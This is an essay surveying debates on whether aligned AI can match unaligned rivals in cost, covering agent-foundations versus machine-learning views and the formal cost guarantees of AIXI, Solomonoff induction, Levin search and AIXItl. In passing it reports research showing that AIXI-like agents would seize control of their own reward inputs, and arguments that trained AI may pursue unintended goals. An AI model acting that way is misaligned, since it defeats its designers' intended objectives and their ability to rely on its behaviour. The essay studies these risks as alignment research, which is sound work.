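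This is the easier reading of "for every", since developers can use the rival's hardware and algorithms. But Dai noticed that the recipes might not combine. Even if programmes A and B each have one, somebody might use the products of both to build an unaligned AI that has no aligned counterpart that needs few extra resources. He thought a meaningful guarantee would have to treat the whole world as one research programme. Christiano replied that he would get A working, then B, then A and B together, starting with the combinations that people seemed most likely to use. That is a reasonable engineering plan, but it wouldn't cover every unaligned AI, as a theorem would need to.

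Dai also expected aligned AI to have costs that no theorem would capture, because an AI that serves complicated human values is harder to design, maintain and protect from attack than one that only makes paperclips. Taylor thought that, even without a theorem, researchers would eventually have something close to a fundamental obstruction if they kept building aligned versions of existing algorithms and each version lacked some source of the original's power.

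Christiano had already identified a possible obstacle, a translation system that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation the model rates highest. He said he might never find an equally efficient aligned version, in which case his most ambitious goal would be impossible. He still didn't think anyone had shown that alignment must be expensive. When another commenter predicted strong trade-offs between safety and performance, he replied that an aligned system might cost an extra 1,000 per cent or 0.1 per cent to run, and that both seemed quite plausible. He guessed that the overhead would be sublinear.

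Christiano's proposals don't cover every rival either. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* examines ALBA, his scheme for building an aligned learning system in stages, where people use the AI from earlier stages to oversee the next. Taylor says that ALBA can match only rivals whose abilities come from learning, not those that rely on forms of search or logic that are hard to learn, or that imitate the organisation of a human brain. Christiano accepted the limit, but said that learning was the dominant component of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion.

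Taylor's other objection is that analysing ALBA requires modelling the humans in it as agents with limited computing, and that no existing model of agents is adequate for this. Christiano thought he could manage without such a model by using more abstract notions, such as optimisation power, and by relying on plausible empirical assumptions with very good evidence behind them. He didn't expect a formal proof. So although he insisted on a cost requirement that MIRI's theories left out, he had no mathematical theory in which to prove that anyone had met it.

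Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who joined the same discussion, thought that messy versus principled AI was a false choice. She held that solving alignment requires a mathematical definition of an aligned AI and a proof that a particular algorithm satisfies it, or at least a precise conjecture with a lot of evidence for it. Either a messy or a principled algorithm could meet that standard. Christiano disagreed that safety always needs such a theory. He could imagine a system that is intelligent only insofar as it imitates a particular human. People would have no special reason to fear such a system, he thought, but he didn't know how to build a competitive one.

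### Solving the problem or deferring it

Christiano made a related complaint in a 2018 exchange with Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He said that agent foundations would mainly postpone the central difficulties of aligning machine learning, unless people planned to avoid large-scale machine learning. Bensinger answered that Soares expected any aligned AI to combine ordinary machine learning with quite different components. He thought the more important disagreement was about how hard it would be to resolve those difficulties with the machine-learning methods of the time.

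Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, in which natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes without making this their explicit goal. Yudkowsky expects an AI trained hard for one purpose to end up with other goals in much the same way. Christiano replied that nothing in natural selection worked to prevent this, whereas developers can create situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour, and can use a system nearly as smart as the one in training to help oversee it. He thought the task was more like breeding an animal for docility than breeding one to care about some precise goal. Bensinger agreed that this weakened the analogy, but said people still disagreed about how much work of this kind would be needed.

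The two approaches would have different costs. If Soares was right about the components, somebody would have to develop new ones that could compete with the products of a much larger field. Under Christiano's approach, developers could keep the standard components and pay for oversight. An overseer that cost as much to run as the AI and checked every output would double the running cost. Checking one output in a hundred, if that were enough, would add 1 percent.

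### Whether alignment has to be competitive

A developer who is far enough ahead can afford an expensive method. Suppose that the cost of building any given system halves every year and that all developers have the same budget. An aligned system with an overhead of 2 then becomes affordable one year after its unaligned benchmark, so a one-year lead is enough. An overhead of 1.01 requires a lead of about five days, and an overhead of 101 requires about six years and eight months. A lead helps less with running costs, because the aligned system will keep costing more for every task.

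MIRI's researchers hoped partly that an aligned project would get ahead of its rivals. According to Taylor, Soares thought a good outcome depended on an aligned project having a substantial advantage, which might come from a sudden burst of progress, better algorithms or better coordination. One participant in the discussion of her account wanted to build the minimum AI system capable of stabilising the strategic situation, and then use the extra time to decide what to do with the future. This plan requires an aligned AI to reach that capability before its rivals, but not to match them indefinitely. Taylor said that Soares, too, worried that aligned AI might be at an extremely large disadvantage in efficiency.

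The alternative is an agreement to slow down. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Taylor argues that powerful actors can coordinate, and that altruistic ones should be better at it than others. Christiano replied that he had never assumed they couldn't, and agreed that good coordination can make up for technical weakness. But he worried that a weak actor that stands to gain from unrestrained competition would refuse to join even a perfectly coordinated coalition unless the others offered it extremely generous terms or used force. He therefore described alignment as a first line of defence, or as a complement to measures such as regulation.

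One commenter on Christiano's 2017 requirements doubted that good outcomes strictly need them. In the commenter's view, researchers might spend years neither meeting the requirements nor proving them impossible, even though the systems people built in practice would have been robust enough. Christiano's reply depends on his experience that most theoretical problems either have a solution or are impossible for a reason people can understand. He also thought that convincing evidence of an obstruction would help persuade AI researchers to coordinate. If he is wrong about how often theoretical problems get resolved, the commenter's objection is serious.

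Even with a cheap alignment method, people would need to coordinate if other dangerous technologies follow AI. In reply to Dai, Christiano estimated how much these later dangers reduce the value of alignment research. Let P<sub>1</sub> be the probability that people learn to coordinate before AI would become catastrophic without alignment, and let P<sub>2</sub> be the probability that they do so before the next such danger. If there is no later danger, solving alignment prevents catastrophe whenever coordination would have come too late, so its value is 1 − P<sub>1</sub>. If there is one, alignment helps only when people learn to coordinate in the extra time it provides, so its value is P<sub>2</sub> − P<sub>1</sub>. With P<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and P<sub>2</sub> = 0.6, the later danger reduces the value from 0.8 to 0.4.

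Christiano thought later dangers would reduce the value of solving alignment by no more than half. This assumes that people who have failed to coordinate before advanced AI have at least an even chance of coordinating before the next catastrophe. Dai said that chance seemed really high. If it is one in ten, P<sub>2</sub> is 0.28 and the value of solving alignment falls to 0.08, even if the solution costs nothing.

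## The case that ideal-agent theory does not bear on deep learning

Christiano objects that theories of ideal agents leave out an important cost. Other critics doubt that these theories would help with deep learning even if they included that cost, because neural networks may have too little in common with AIXI or a logical inductor. These critics mainly target MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs. Rice and Manheim (2022) call this work one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

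### An engineer's objection

In a 2015 discussion with Jessica Taylor about what belonged on MIRI's research forum, an engineer argued that AIXI had shown that all the complexity of general intelligence lies in the practicalities, because the incomputable theory is "dead simple but utterly divorced from practice". He said AI research had produced many special-purpose techniques but no single efficient method for general intelligence. He thought the human mind was a patchwork and expected the first superintelligent systems to be a patchwork of these techniques, in which case a safety proof for AIXI would apply to a machine that nobody builds.

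He agreed that every problem is easier on a computer with unlimited power, but saw no use in this because no such computer exists. He wanted MIRI to work with engineers on small problems instead, such as recommendation software that shows whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Making that software respect its creators' values would do some good immediately, and he thought the lessons were more likely to carry over to larger systems. He also argued that a theory-first programme is useless until it is nearly complete. He expected the first general AI in 10 to 15 years, between 2025 and 2030.

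The point about time has held up, since MIRI gave up its programme in 2024 partly because AI was advancing too fast for it. The point about the patchwork is weaker now, because a large language model learns to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems through much the same training. That makes a general theory of learning more plausible than the engineer allowed, though it doesn't make the model resemble AIXI.

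AIXI's simplicity also proves less than he claimed. AIXI maximises a reward that somebody else supplies, so it does not solve problems such as Soares's diamond example. Taylor replied that she would love the incomputable theory of *friendly* AI to be that simple. Another participant cited results from studying AIXI. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their own inputs to get reward. In experiments in the 1950s, rats similarly kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuitry, even instead of eating. Engineers can take this warning seriously without building AIXI, but they would need some reason to think that a trained network pursues reward as AIXI does.

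### Approximations without an ideal

Jacob Cannell, replying to Soares's essay on MIRI's approach, questioned whether there is an ideal to study. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where he saw no right answer and endless approximations that make different trade-offs between usefulness and the resources they use. A graphics system combines a few simple principles with many special cases. Programmers judge a new technique by trying it, because the trade-offs are too complicated to analyse formally. If AI is like this, people can find *c* and *ε* for each alignment method only by measuring them.

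The comparison supports Cannell less than he thought. One of his examples, bidirectional path tracing, estimates the solution to the rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986 as an exact description of how light travels between surfaces. Nobody solves that equation exactly for a realistic scene, but programmers use it to define a correct picture, which is the role Yudkowsky gives to Shannon's chess program.

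Cannell also thought that assuming unlimited computing could lead people to look for the wrong algorithm. Suppose the task is to simulate an infinite universe. Someone with unlimited computing would naturally start by simulating all of it. A practical program, like some video games, would compute only what the observer sees, so the computing it needs wouldn't depend on the size of the universe. Soares answered, as Wentworth did later, that nobody has to use the extra computing. That is true, but Cannell was talking about the difficulty of finding the right algorithm.

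Another participant applied the same point to Soares's worry that the diamond-making computer might switch to a model of the world that has no carbon atoms in it. The participant said this worry assumes a single true model, which only a system with unlimited computing could use for everything. A limited system would keep several models and switch to a more detailed one when the extra precision was worth the computing time. Its designers would have to make sure that "carbon atom" in the coarse model matched the right arrangement of particles in the fine one. This is a different problem, though still a hard one, and the participant expected ordinary AI researchers to solve it because no general AI would work without a solution.

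Soares defended the search for theory with an example from the history of AI. In the 1970s, programmers built expert systems, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. They could have said that the world is too messy for anything but special cases. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, a precise way to represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and these replaced a whole class of improvised solutions. Cannell answered that they had done so in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, computer vision and speech recognition, hand-written systems remained dominant for decades, until neural networks replaced most of them. Cannell's examples suggest that better theory rarely replaces heuristics, though Pearl's success shows that it can.

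### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo named the underlying disagreement "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, notes that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with exact equations and prove things about it. Biologists can't write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum, and would find it natural to think that there is an ideal decision theory, or one correct degree of belief for any given evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.

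Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, mainly because it is so messy in humans, animals and neural networks. He didn't count AIXI as evidence against this. He said a brute-force method is no more a simple and powerful theory of intelligence than physics is a simple and powerful description of biology. He admitted that human intelligence works well in many situations it didn't evolve for, which favours the realists. But an animal can also thrive in a new environment without its fitness becoming any easier to put into an equation.

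One commenter defended the realists with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets must move in circles because a circle is the simplest shape, and the other says that nature is too complicated for any exact rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors discover the true orbits. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically. If the two groups were studying what makes people happy or why start-ups succeed, he argued, the first might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions while the second learned from experiments.

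By 2020 Ngo thought the central question was how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems people worry about. This version applies more directly to ideal agents, and someone could accept that rationality has exact laws and still think we can learn little from the limit. Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically". He now holds a view close to the realism he once criticised, and thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

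### Theories too imprecise to build on

Rohin Shah's objection depends on whether researchers will find laws of intelligence precise enough to use, not on whether exact laws exist. People build complicated things in layers. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python doesn't think about the machine code underneath, because the answer is practically always right. This reliability lets others build on the programmer's work, and still others build on theirs. A search engine couldn't have been built without logic gates, even though nobody could explain it purely in terms of them.

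Errors accumulate when a design relies on an imprecise theory. If the design depends on 100 rules that each hold 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chance that they all hold is about 37 per cent. Shah thinks imprecise theories can still support things one level above them. For example, people who know roughly how evolution works can infer that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. But he believes, with weak confidence, that advanced AI is at least two levels above MIRI's theories, because the theories would have to change how people do machine learning, and those changes would then have to produce safe AI.

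A defender of MIRI's research pointed out that people have built valuable companies and governments on quite imprecise theories of management and liberty. Shah classed these companies and governments as one level up from the theories. The defender also said that engineers can allow for errors if they know how large the errors are, as computer designers do when they build machines that keep working after some transistors fail. Shah agreed, but doubted that a mathematical theory of rationality would have error bounds tight enough to be useful. He said that theories of how well deep learning performs on new data mostly don't have such bounds either.

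Abram Demski suggested another way to reach high confidence, which is to look, as computer security experts do, for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Those experts don't usually need an exact model of an attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions must be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory makes it hard even to state them. Demski agreed that the theory might well not arrive in time to affect real AI, but he worked on it because he was even more pessimistic about managing without it.

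Shah also said that if MIRI planned to build aligned AI without machine learning, he would ask when its theory would include computational complexity, the study of how much computing problems require. This leaves MIRI with two difficult options. A theory that works through deep learning can leave deep-learning engineers to account for most of the cost, but it must be precise enough to guide them. A theory that replaces deep learning doesn't have to guide those engineers, but it must account for the whole cost. A much less precise theory could still give people clearer concepts for noticing and explaining problems in AI systems, but those concepts don't provide a value for *c*.

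### A funder's estimate

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, considered how much agent-design research his organisation should support. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed versions of the case for this research. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he couldn't find any case of someone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, which he considered a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for.

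Dewey also thought the ideal descriptions might be too demanding for any practical system. Developers would then have to use approximations, which might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. He said he had gathered no evidence about this, but it is the objection that bears most directly on the competitiveness statement. A theorist may prove that an ideal agent with no tolerable *c* is aligned, and an engineer may build an approximation with a tolerable *c*, but without a proof that the approximation is aligned, neither has shown that one program meets both requirements.

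He thought mature agent-design research had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10 per cent chance once he allowed for the alternatives. He preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. His doubt came partly from the unenthusiastic reviews that seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's advisers had given five of MIRI's papers. He still wanted to fund some of the work, because few others would and he thought a 10 per cent chance was worth having.

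Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as searching a tree of possible actions and preferring simpler explanations. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better showed what basic theory can do. He also gave an example of an early design choice that caused trouble for decades. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes as a result. This is a good reason to think carefully before building, but a theory of ideal agents helps only if it would reveal the corresponding mistakes in a neural network.

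### Mathematics without experiments

The dispute resumed in 2025, when language models were widely available for experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explains why he doesn't run any. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, building one to experiment on would be too dangerous, and existing models don't show the behaviour he is interested in. He thinks researchers already have the information they need and only have to make sense of it. He compares his field to computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

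An anonymous critic attacked this comparison in a long reply, arguing that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may also be an exception, an intuitive idea that happened to have a neat formal definition, while many others, such as consciousness, still have none. Researchers find out which sort of idea they have through experiments. Humans and language models are both somewhat agent-like and available for study, so the critic asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents that describes neither. Soares himself expected the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. The critic added in a footnote that a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time may be worthless in practice, because the constants can be enormous.

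Another commenter answered with a list of ideas that began as theory or thought experiments, including Einstein's relativity, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The commenter added that most experiments fail too, and that counting failures ignores how valuable the successes were. The critic replied that those theories succeeded because scientists later tested theories and threw out the ones that failed. One commenter also corrected Altair's claim that Turing developed his theory to build better computers, saying that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Turing's work therefore shows that theory can turn out to be useful, but not that people can reliably produce a useful theory when they need one.

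A different critic compared the field to string theory, which describes events at energies that no experiment can reach. This critic objected to the field's "persistent failure" to connect idealised models to real systems. Altair answered that he does want testable predictions about current and near-future AI, and that most of his colleagues don't work by reasoning about idealised superintelligence. He also said that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality, since he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic. But after more than three years he had no theory definite enough to test, and he wouldn't be surprised if he needed a few more years. Another participant cited experiments that compare language models with Solomonoff induction as some evidence of a connection, but called it very loose. Altair's position is consistent, but it gives outsiders no way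 to tell whether the research is slow or has gone wrong.

### What the defences concede about cost

Some defenders of ideal-agent theory think critics are applying a double standard. A well-known theorem in machine learning shows that neural networks can approximate practically any function if they can be as large as necessary. The defenders argue that if machine-learning theorists can assume unlimited computing, so can people who study agents. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to idealisation as such. But the theorem doesn't establish how many neurons engineers will need in practice, or whether training will find the right connections. Engineers can manage without that information because they can train a network of a practical size and measure how well it does, which nobody can do with AIXI itself.

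Cole Wyeth defends the theory with a weaker claim. In *Modeling versus Implementation* he argues that an agent with unlimited computing but incomplete knowledge is a roughly appropriate model of an agent much smarter than everything it deals with. Similarly, a chess player facing a far stronger opponent can do quite well by assuming that the opponent will find the best move, without knowing how. Wyeth is fairly comfortable using such models to predict why an alignment plan will fail. To conclude that a plan will succeed, he says, people need to know that the model will stay accurate as the AI becomes vastly more intelligent, which is why he likes models of agents already at the limit of intelligence.

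Wyeth concedes that these models leave out how an AI starts on the path to that limit. They therefore also leave out the period in which aligned and unaligned projects compete, when *c* matters most. AIXI also plans explicitly to maximise its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward to train behaviour that the system later carries out. Wyeth mentions this difference, which limits how much we can learn about a trained network from AIXI, even if both are highly intelligent. He also doesn't expect a more transparent kind of AI to overtake deep learning easily.

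In a comment on Wyeth's post, Vanessa Kosoy places research on a spectrum from exact code to loose models. She distinguishes four levels, each with a different consequence for cost.

| What the theorems describe | How the real AI relates to it | What this means for cost |
|---|---|---|
| The exact algorithm in the AI | They are the same | A proven cost bound would apply to the real system |
| An algorithm that is feasible but uncompetitive | The code is conceptually very close | The real code has to be cheaper than the algorithm in the theorem |
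| An idealised algorithm that inspired the real one | Heuristics do much of the work | People have to measure the cost of the real system |
| Something like AIXI | There is little direct resemblance | The theory gives no usable figure |

Her example of the third level is the relation between Q-learning and DQN. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and under certain conditions its entries provably converge to the right values. A table with a row for every possible video-game screen would be impossibly large, so DQN uses a neural network to estimate the values instead. DQN needs far fewer computing resources and plays many games well, but the proof for the table doesn't apply to the network. Dewey feared that theories of ideal agents would likewise fail to apply to deep learning.

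Kosoy wants safety research to stay as close to exact code as possible, and suggests ways to use heuristics without giving up the theorems. A heuristic could supply a formal certificate with each suggestion, so that the rest of the program accepts only suggestions it can check. Or theorists could prove that the whole system does no worse than some simple fixed policy, such as doing nothing, whatever the heuristic proposes. The heuristic might then be the same neural network that a competitor uses, and much of the overhead would come from the certificates and the checking. But a guarantee that the system does no worse than it would by doing nothing puts no limit on *ε*, since a system that rejected every suggestion would satisfy it. Developers would still have to test how much of the network's ability the system kept.

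Wyeth agreed with the spectrum but thought it unrealistic to do better than its last two levels. Someone replied, "Hold my beer". If Wyeth is right, no theorem will give the value of *c* for the AI that people actually run.

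## What AIXI and its bounded versions can say about cost

AIXI has an exact definition, so anyone can check whether it has a place for the cost of computing. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a formula for the action the agent takes at step *k*. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

> *a*<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>*a*<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>*e*<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>*a*<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>*e*<sub>m</sub></sub> (*R*<sub>k</sub> + … + *R*<sub>m</sub>) · Σ<sub>*q* : *q*(*a*<sub>1</sub>…*a*<sub>m</sub>) = *e*<sub>1</sub>…*e*<sub>m</sub></sub> 2<sup>−*l*(*q*)</sup>

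Each *a* is an action, and each *e* is what the agent perceives in response, including a reward *R* (capitalized because *r* already stands for a rival's cost). The agent plans up to step *m* and ignores everything after it.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program *q* that could be the environment, meaning every program that would output exactly the perceptions *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>m</sub> given the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>. Some of those perceptions have already happened, which rules out any program that would have output different ones. Each remaining program has a weight of 2<sup>−*l*(*q*)</sup>, where *l*(*q*) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The bracket in the middle adds up the rewards along one possible future. The alternating max and Σ signs describe how the agent plans. At each step, it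 averages the total reward over what it might perceive after each action and picks the action with the highest average, assuming it will also choose the best actions later.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13, and AIXI has one action left. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so their shares are 8/9 and 1/9. A cautious action earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, a bold action earns 10 if the longer one is right, and each earns nothing otherwise. The weighted averages are 0.89 and 1.11, so AIXI takes the bold action. The real calculation has the same form but covers infinitely many programs.

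### Why thinking is free for AIXI

The formula doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to evaluate it. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that take turns exchanging messages and can't read each other's working memory. The environment waits for each action, however long it takes. A designer can't subtract the agent's electricity bill from its reward, because the reward comes from *q*, which receives only the actions. AIXI could learn that people in its world pay to rent computers, but it would never need to rent one to think with. Even if someone changed the model so that the environment could penalize computing time, the penalty would be undefined for AIXI, which is incomputable and so has no running time.

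Hutter deliberately left computing time out of his theory, and he illustrates the effect with RSA encryption. RSA protects messages with a public number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. A program that finds them by trying every possible divisor is only a few lines long, so AIXI needs very little information to learn to decrypt the messages, and Hutter counts the task as easy. On a real computer, the same program would run for far longer than anyone could wait. The theory measures how many rounds of interaction an agent needs, not how long it computes. Hutter considers separating the two one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible.

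### What Solomonoff induction guarantees about its rivals

Although AIXI's definition doesn't include its own cost, its method of prediction has a guarantee about how its log loss compares with that of rival forecasters. Log loss is a standard way to score forecasts. A forecaster loses 1 bit for giving a probability of 1/2 to what happened, and 3 bits for giving it 1/8.

Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a whole sequence of data *x*, and let *μ*(*x*) be the probability that some computable rival gives to it. Solomonoff induction averages over all programs, including the rival. The rival's weight in the average is about 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>, where *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program for *μ*. The average can't be smaller than the rival's own contribution to it, so *M*(*x*) is at least about 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> · *μ*(*x*). Leike and Hutter (2017),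 in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call this property the crucial ingredient in the method's success. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about loss:

> total loss of Solomonoff induction ≤ total loss of the rival + about *K*(*μ*) bits

The excess never grows beyond that limit, however long the data and however poor the rival. Against a rival 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 0.001 bits more per prediction over a million predictions. Hutter also bounds the number of mistakes when *μ* describes how the data arise. If a forecaster who knew this 1,000-bit *μ* would make 10 million mistakes, Solomonoff induction would make at most about 168,000 more, or 1.7 per cent.

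The bound is much weaker when Solomonoff induction is compared with the predictors that matter to AI developers. A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits. Unless a much shorter program can reproduce it, Solomonoff induction could lose 1 bit more per prediction than the network over the first 16 billion predictions, giving half as much probability to every correct answer. A program that repeated the network's training from scratch might be shorter, which would tighten the bound even if the program took months to run.

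Under this bound, the *ε* in the competitiveness statement is about *K*(*μ*) bits in total. But *K*(*μ*) measures only the rival's length, so a short program that takes a century to make each prediction gets more weight than a slightly longer one that takes a microsecond.

### How far AIXI is from a program

AIXI is incomputable whichever programming language we use to measure the length of its programs. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If AIXI could be written as a program, an environment could contain a copy of it. This environment could give no reward as long as the agent does what the copy does, and full reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI would eventually learn that its present behaviour brings no reward. Because this environment is one of the programs in AIXI's average, AIXI would also expect at least a small gain from doing something else. AIXI always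 takes the best action, so it would do something else. But it can't act differently from the copy, because they are the same program. AIXI therefore can't be written as a program.

Leike and Hutter found two obstacles to the weaker hope that AIXI is limit computable, meaning that a program could make guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's choices. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still described AIXI as limit computable. The first obstacle is ties. A program can keep improving its estimates of what two actions are worth, but if the estimates stay close together, it can't determine whether the actions are exactly equal or one is very slightly better. The second is the original definition of value over an unlimited future, which counts rewards only in futures that never end. An agent with that definition would choose a reward of 0.01 in a world that continues forever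 with no further reward over a reward of 1 in a world that then stops.

A limit computable variant avoids both obstacles by accepting any action whose value is within *ε* of the best and by counting every reward it expects to receive. The case that exact AIXI isn't limit computable is less complete than Leike and Hutter's abstracts suggest. They prove it under the original definition of value, for some choices of programming language. Under the newer definition, their 2017 results prove that exact AIXI is incomputable but leave open whether it is limit computable.

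A developer still can't budget for a limit computable agent. The relevant cost would be the time its guesses take to settle. If a program could calculate an upper limit on that time, the developer could wait that long and read off the answer, which would make the agent computable. Leike and Hutter show that, for some languages, even the *ε*-optimal agent isn't computable. In those cases, no program can calculate an upper limit on the wait.

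### Is AIXI at least as good as any rival?

Hutter's 2003 article claims that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI by definition has the highest expected reward of any agent, averaged over all environments using AIXI's own weights. If that were an objective measure of ability, AIXI would match every rival with *ε* = 0.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or, in Hutter's terms, on the choice of universal machine. This matters little for Solomonoff induction, because switching languages changes the bound on its errors only by a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them. Hutter expected AIXI to depend on the choice only slightly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice can matter enormously.

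The main example is a programming language in which a very short program describes a world that punishes the agent for breaking a rule of behaviour, which can be any computable rule. This world looks like every other world until the agent breaks the rule, after which the agent never receives any reward again. AIXI gives this world so much weight that it follows the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never breaks the rule, it never finds out that the punishment isn't real. If the rule is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI scores 1/3, while tossing a coin would score 1/2.

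The bias is also easy to introduce. If AIXI is to obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, programs from the original language need only about ten extra bits to run in the new one. It would help if mathematicians could single out one language as the natural choice, but Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010 and failed, and Leike and Hutter know of no other answer.

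Similar constructions can produce extreme values of the Legg–Hutter intelligence score, which averages an agent's reward over all environments. AIXI built on a suitable language scores close to the minimum on a test that uses a different language, and the test's language can be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that *every* agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, since for any agent some environments reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, so "at least as good as any rival" means at least as good under AIXI's own weighting of environments.

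Prediction doesn't have this problem because a bad forecast doesn't change what the forecaster sees next. An agent that walks through the wrong door may never get back to try the other one, so no agent can guarantee to keep up with a rival that happened to choose correctly. One remedy is to make the agent explore more, as an agent called BayesExp does. Its average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it finds itself, whatever the language. But it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and its guarantee doesn't ensure safety, because it still holds if the agent falls into a trap and does as well as possible there.

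### Paying for a search through all programs

Several related methods do take computing time into account. The oldest is Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as sudoku. The method runs all programs side by side, gives each program of length *l* a 2<sup>−*l*</sup> share of the computing time, and stops when one produces an answer that passes the check.

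If some program of length *l* can find and check an answer in time *r*, Levin search takes at most about 2<sup>*l*</sup>·*r*. This fits the competitiveness statement almost exactly, with *c* = 2<sup>*l*</sup> and *ε* = 0, and nobody has to know the rival program in advance. If the program takes one second, Levin search takes up to 12 days when the program is 20 bits long and up to about 35,000 years when it is 40 bits long. The factor depends only on the program, so it stays the same for larger sudokus.

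Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces the factor to 5. His algorithm starts with an exact specification of the problem, or with a slow program that solves it, and divides its time between three jobs:

- It spends 10 per cent on going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some other program solves the same problem within a certain time.
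- It spends another 10 per cent on calculating those time limits for the case at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent on running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. It gives the program a fixed number of steps, and doubles the number for the next attempt if the program doesn't finish.

Restarting with doubled limits can waste up to a factor of 4, and using only 80 per cent of the time adds a factor of 1.25, which together make 5. The full bound is:

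> time ≤ 5·*t*<sub>p</sub>(*x*) + *d*<sub>p</sub>·(time to calculate *t*<sub>p</sub>(*x*)) + *c*<sub>p</sub>

Here *t*<sub>p</sub>(*x*) is the proven time limit of the rival program *p* on the input *x*. The other two terms pay for the search, and Hutter calls his estimates of their constants "tremendous". The constant *c*<sub>p</sub> roughly doubles with every extra bit in the proof about *p*. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, about as long as a short sentence, it allows for more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps. (This *c*<sub>p</sub> is an added number of steps, unlike the overhead *c*.)

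The result is impressive if only growth rates matter, because the fixed number of steps becomes a smaller share of the total as problems get larger, and the overhead falls towards 5. That is still short of Christiano's standard, under which it would fall towards 1, and the overhead doesn't get near 5 until the rival needs something like 10<sup>300</sup> steps. Hutter describes his result as another warning about notation that hides constants.

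The theorem also covers only competing algorithms that provably solve a precisely specified problem, such as multiplying matrices. If a method much faster than the known ones exists, along with a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm will eventually find it and run at no less than a fifth of its speed, not counting the time spent searching. The theorem doesn't apply to writing a helpful reply to an email, because nobody has formally specified what makes a reply helpful. Hutter says that the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems, which include most of what people want from AI.

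### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's attempt to do the same for an agent. He wanted an agent that matches every agent with computing time *t* per step while using only *c*·*t* per step, so his goal already had much the same form as the competitiveness statement.

Hutter's simplest idea was to keep AIXI's formula but average only over environments that short, fast programs can describe. The resulting agent outperforms other agents that plan by brute force, but it needs about 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as much computation. Hutter rejected brute-force planners as a standard of comparison because there is little to gain from beating them. One example is a chess program that has to stop its exhaustive search early.

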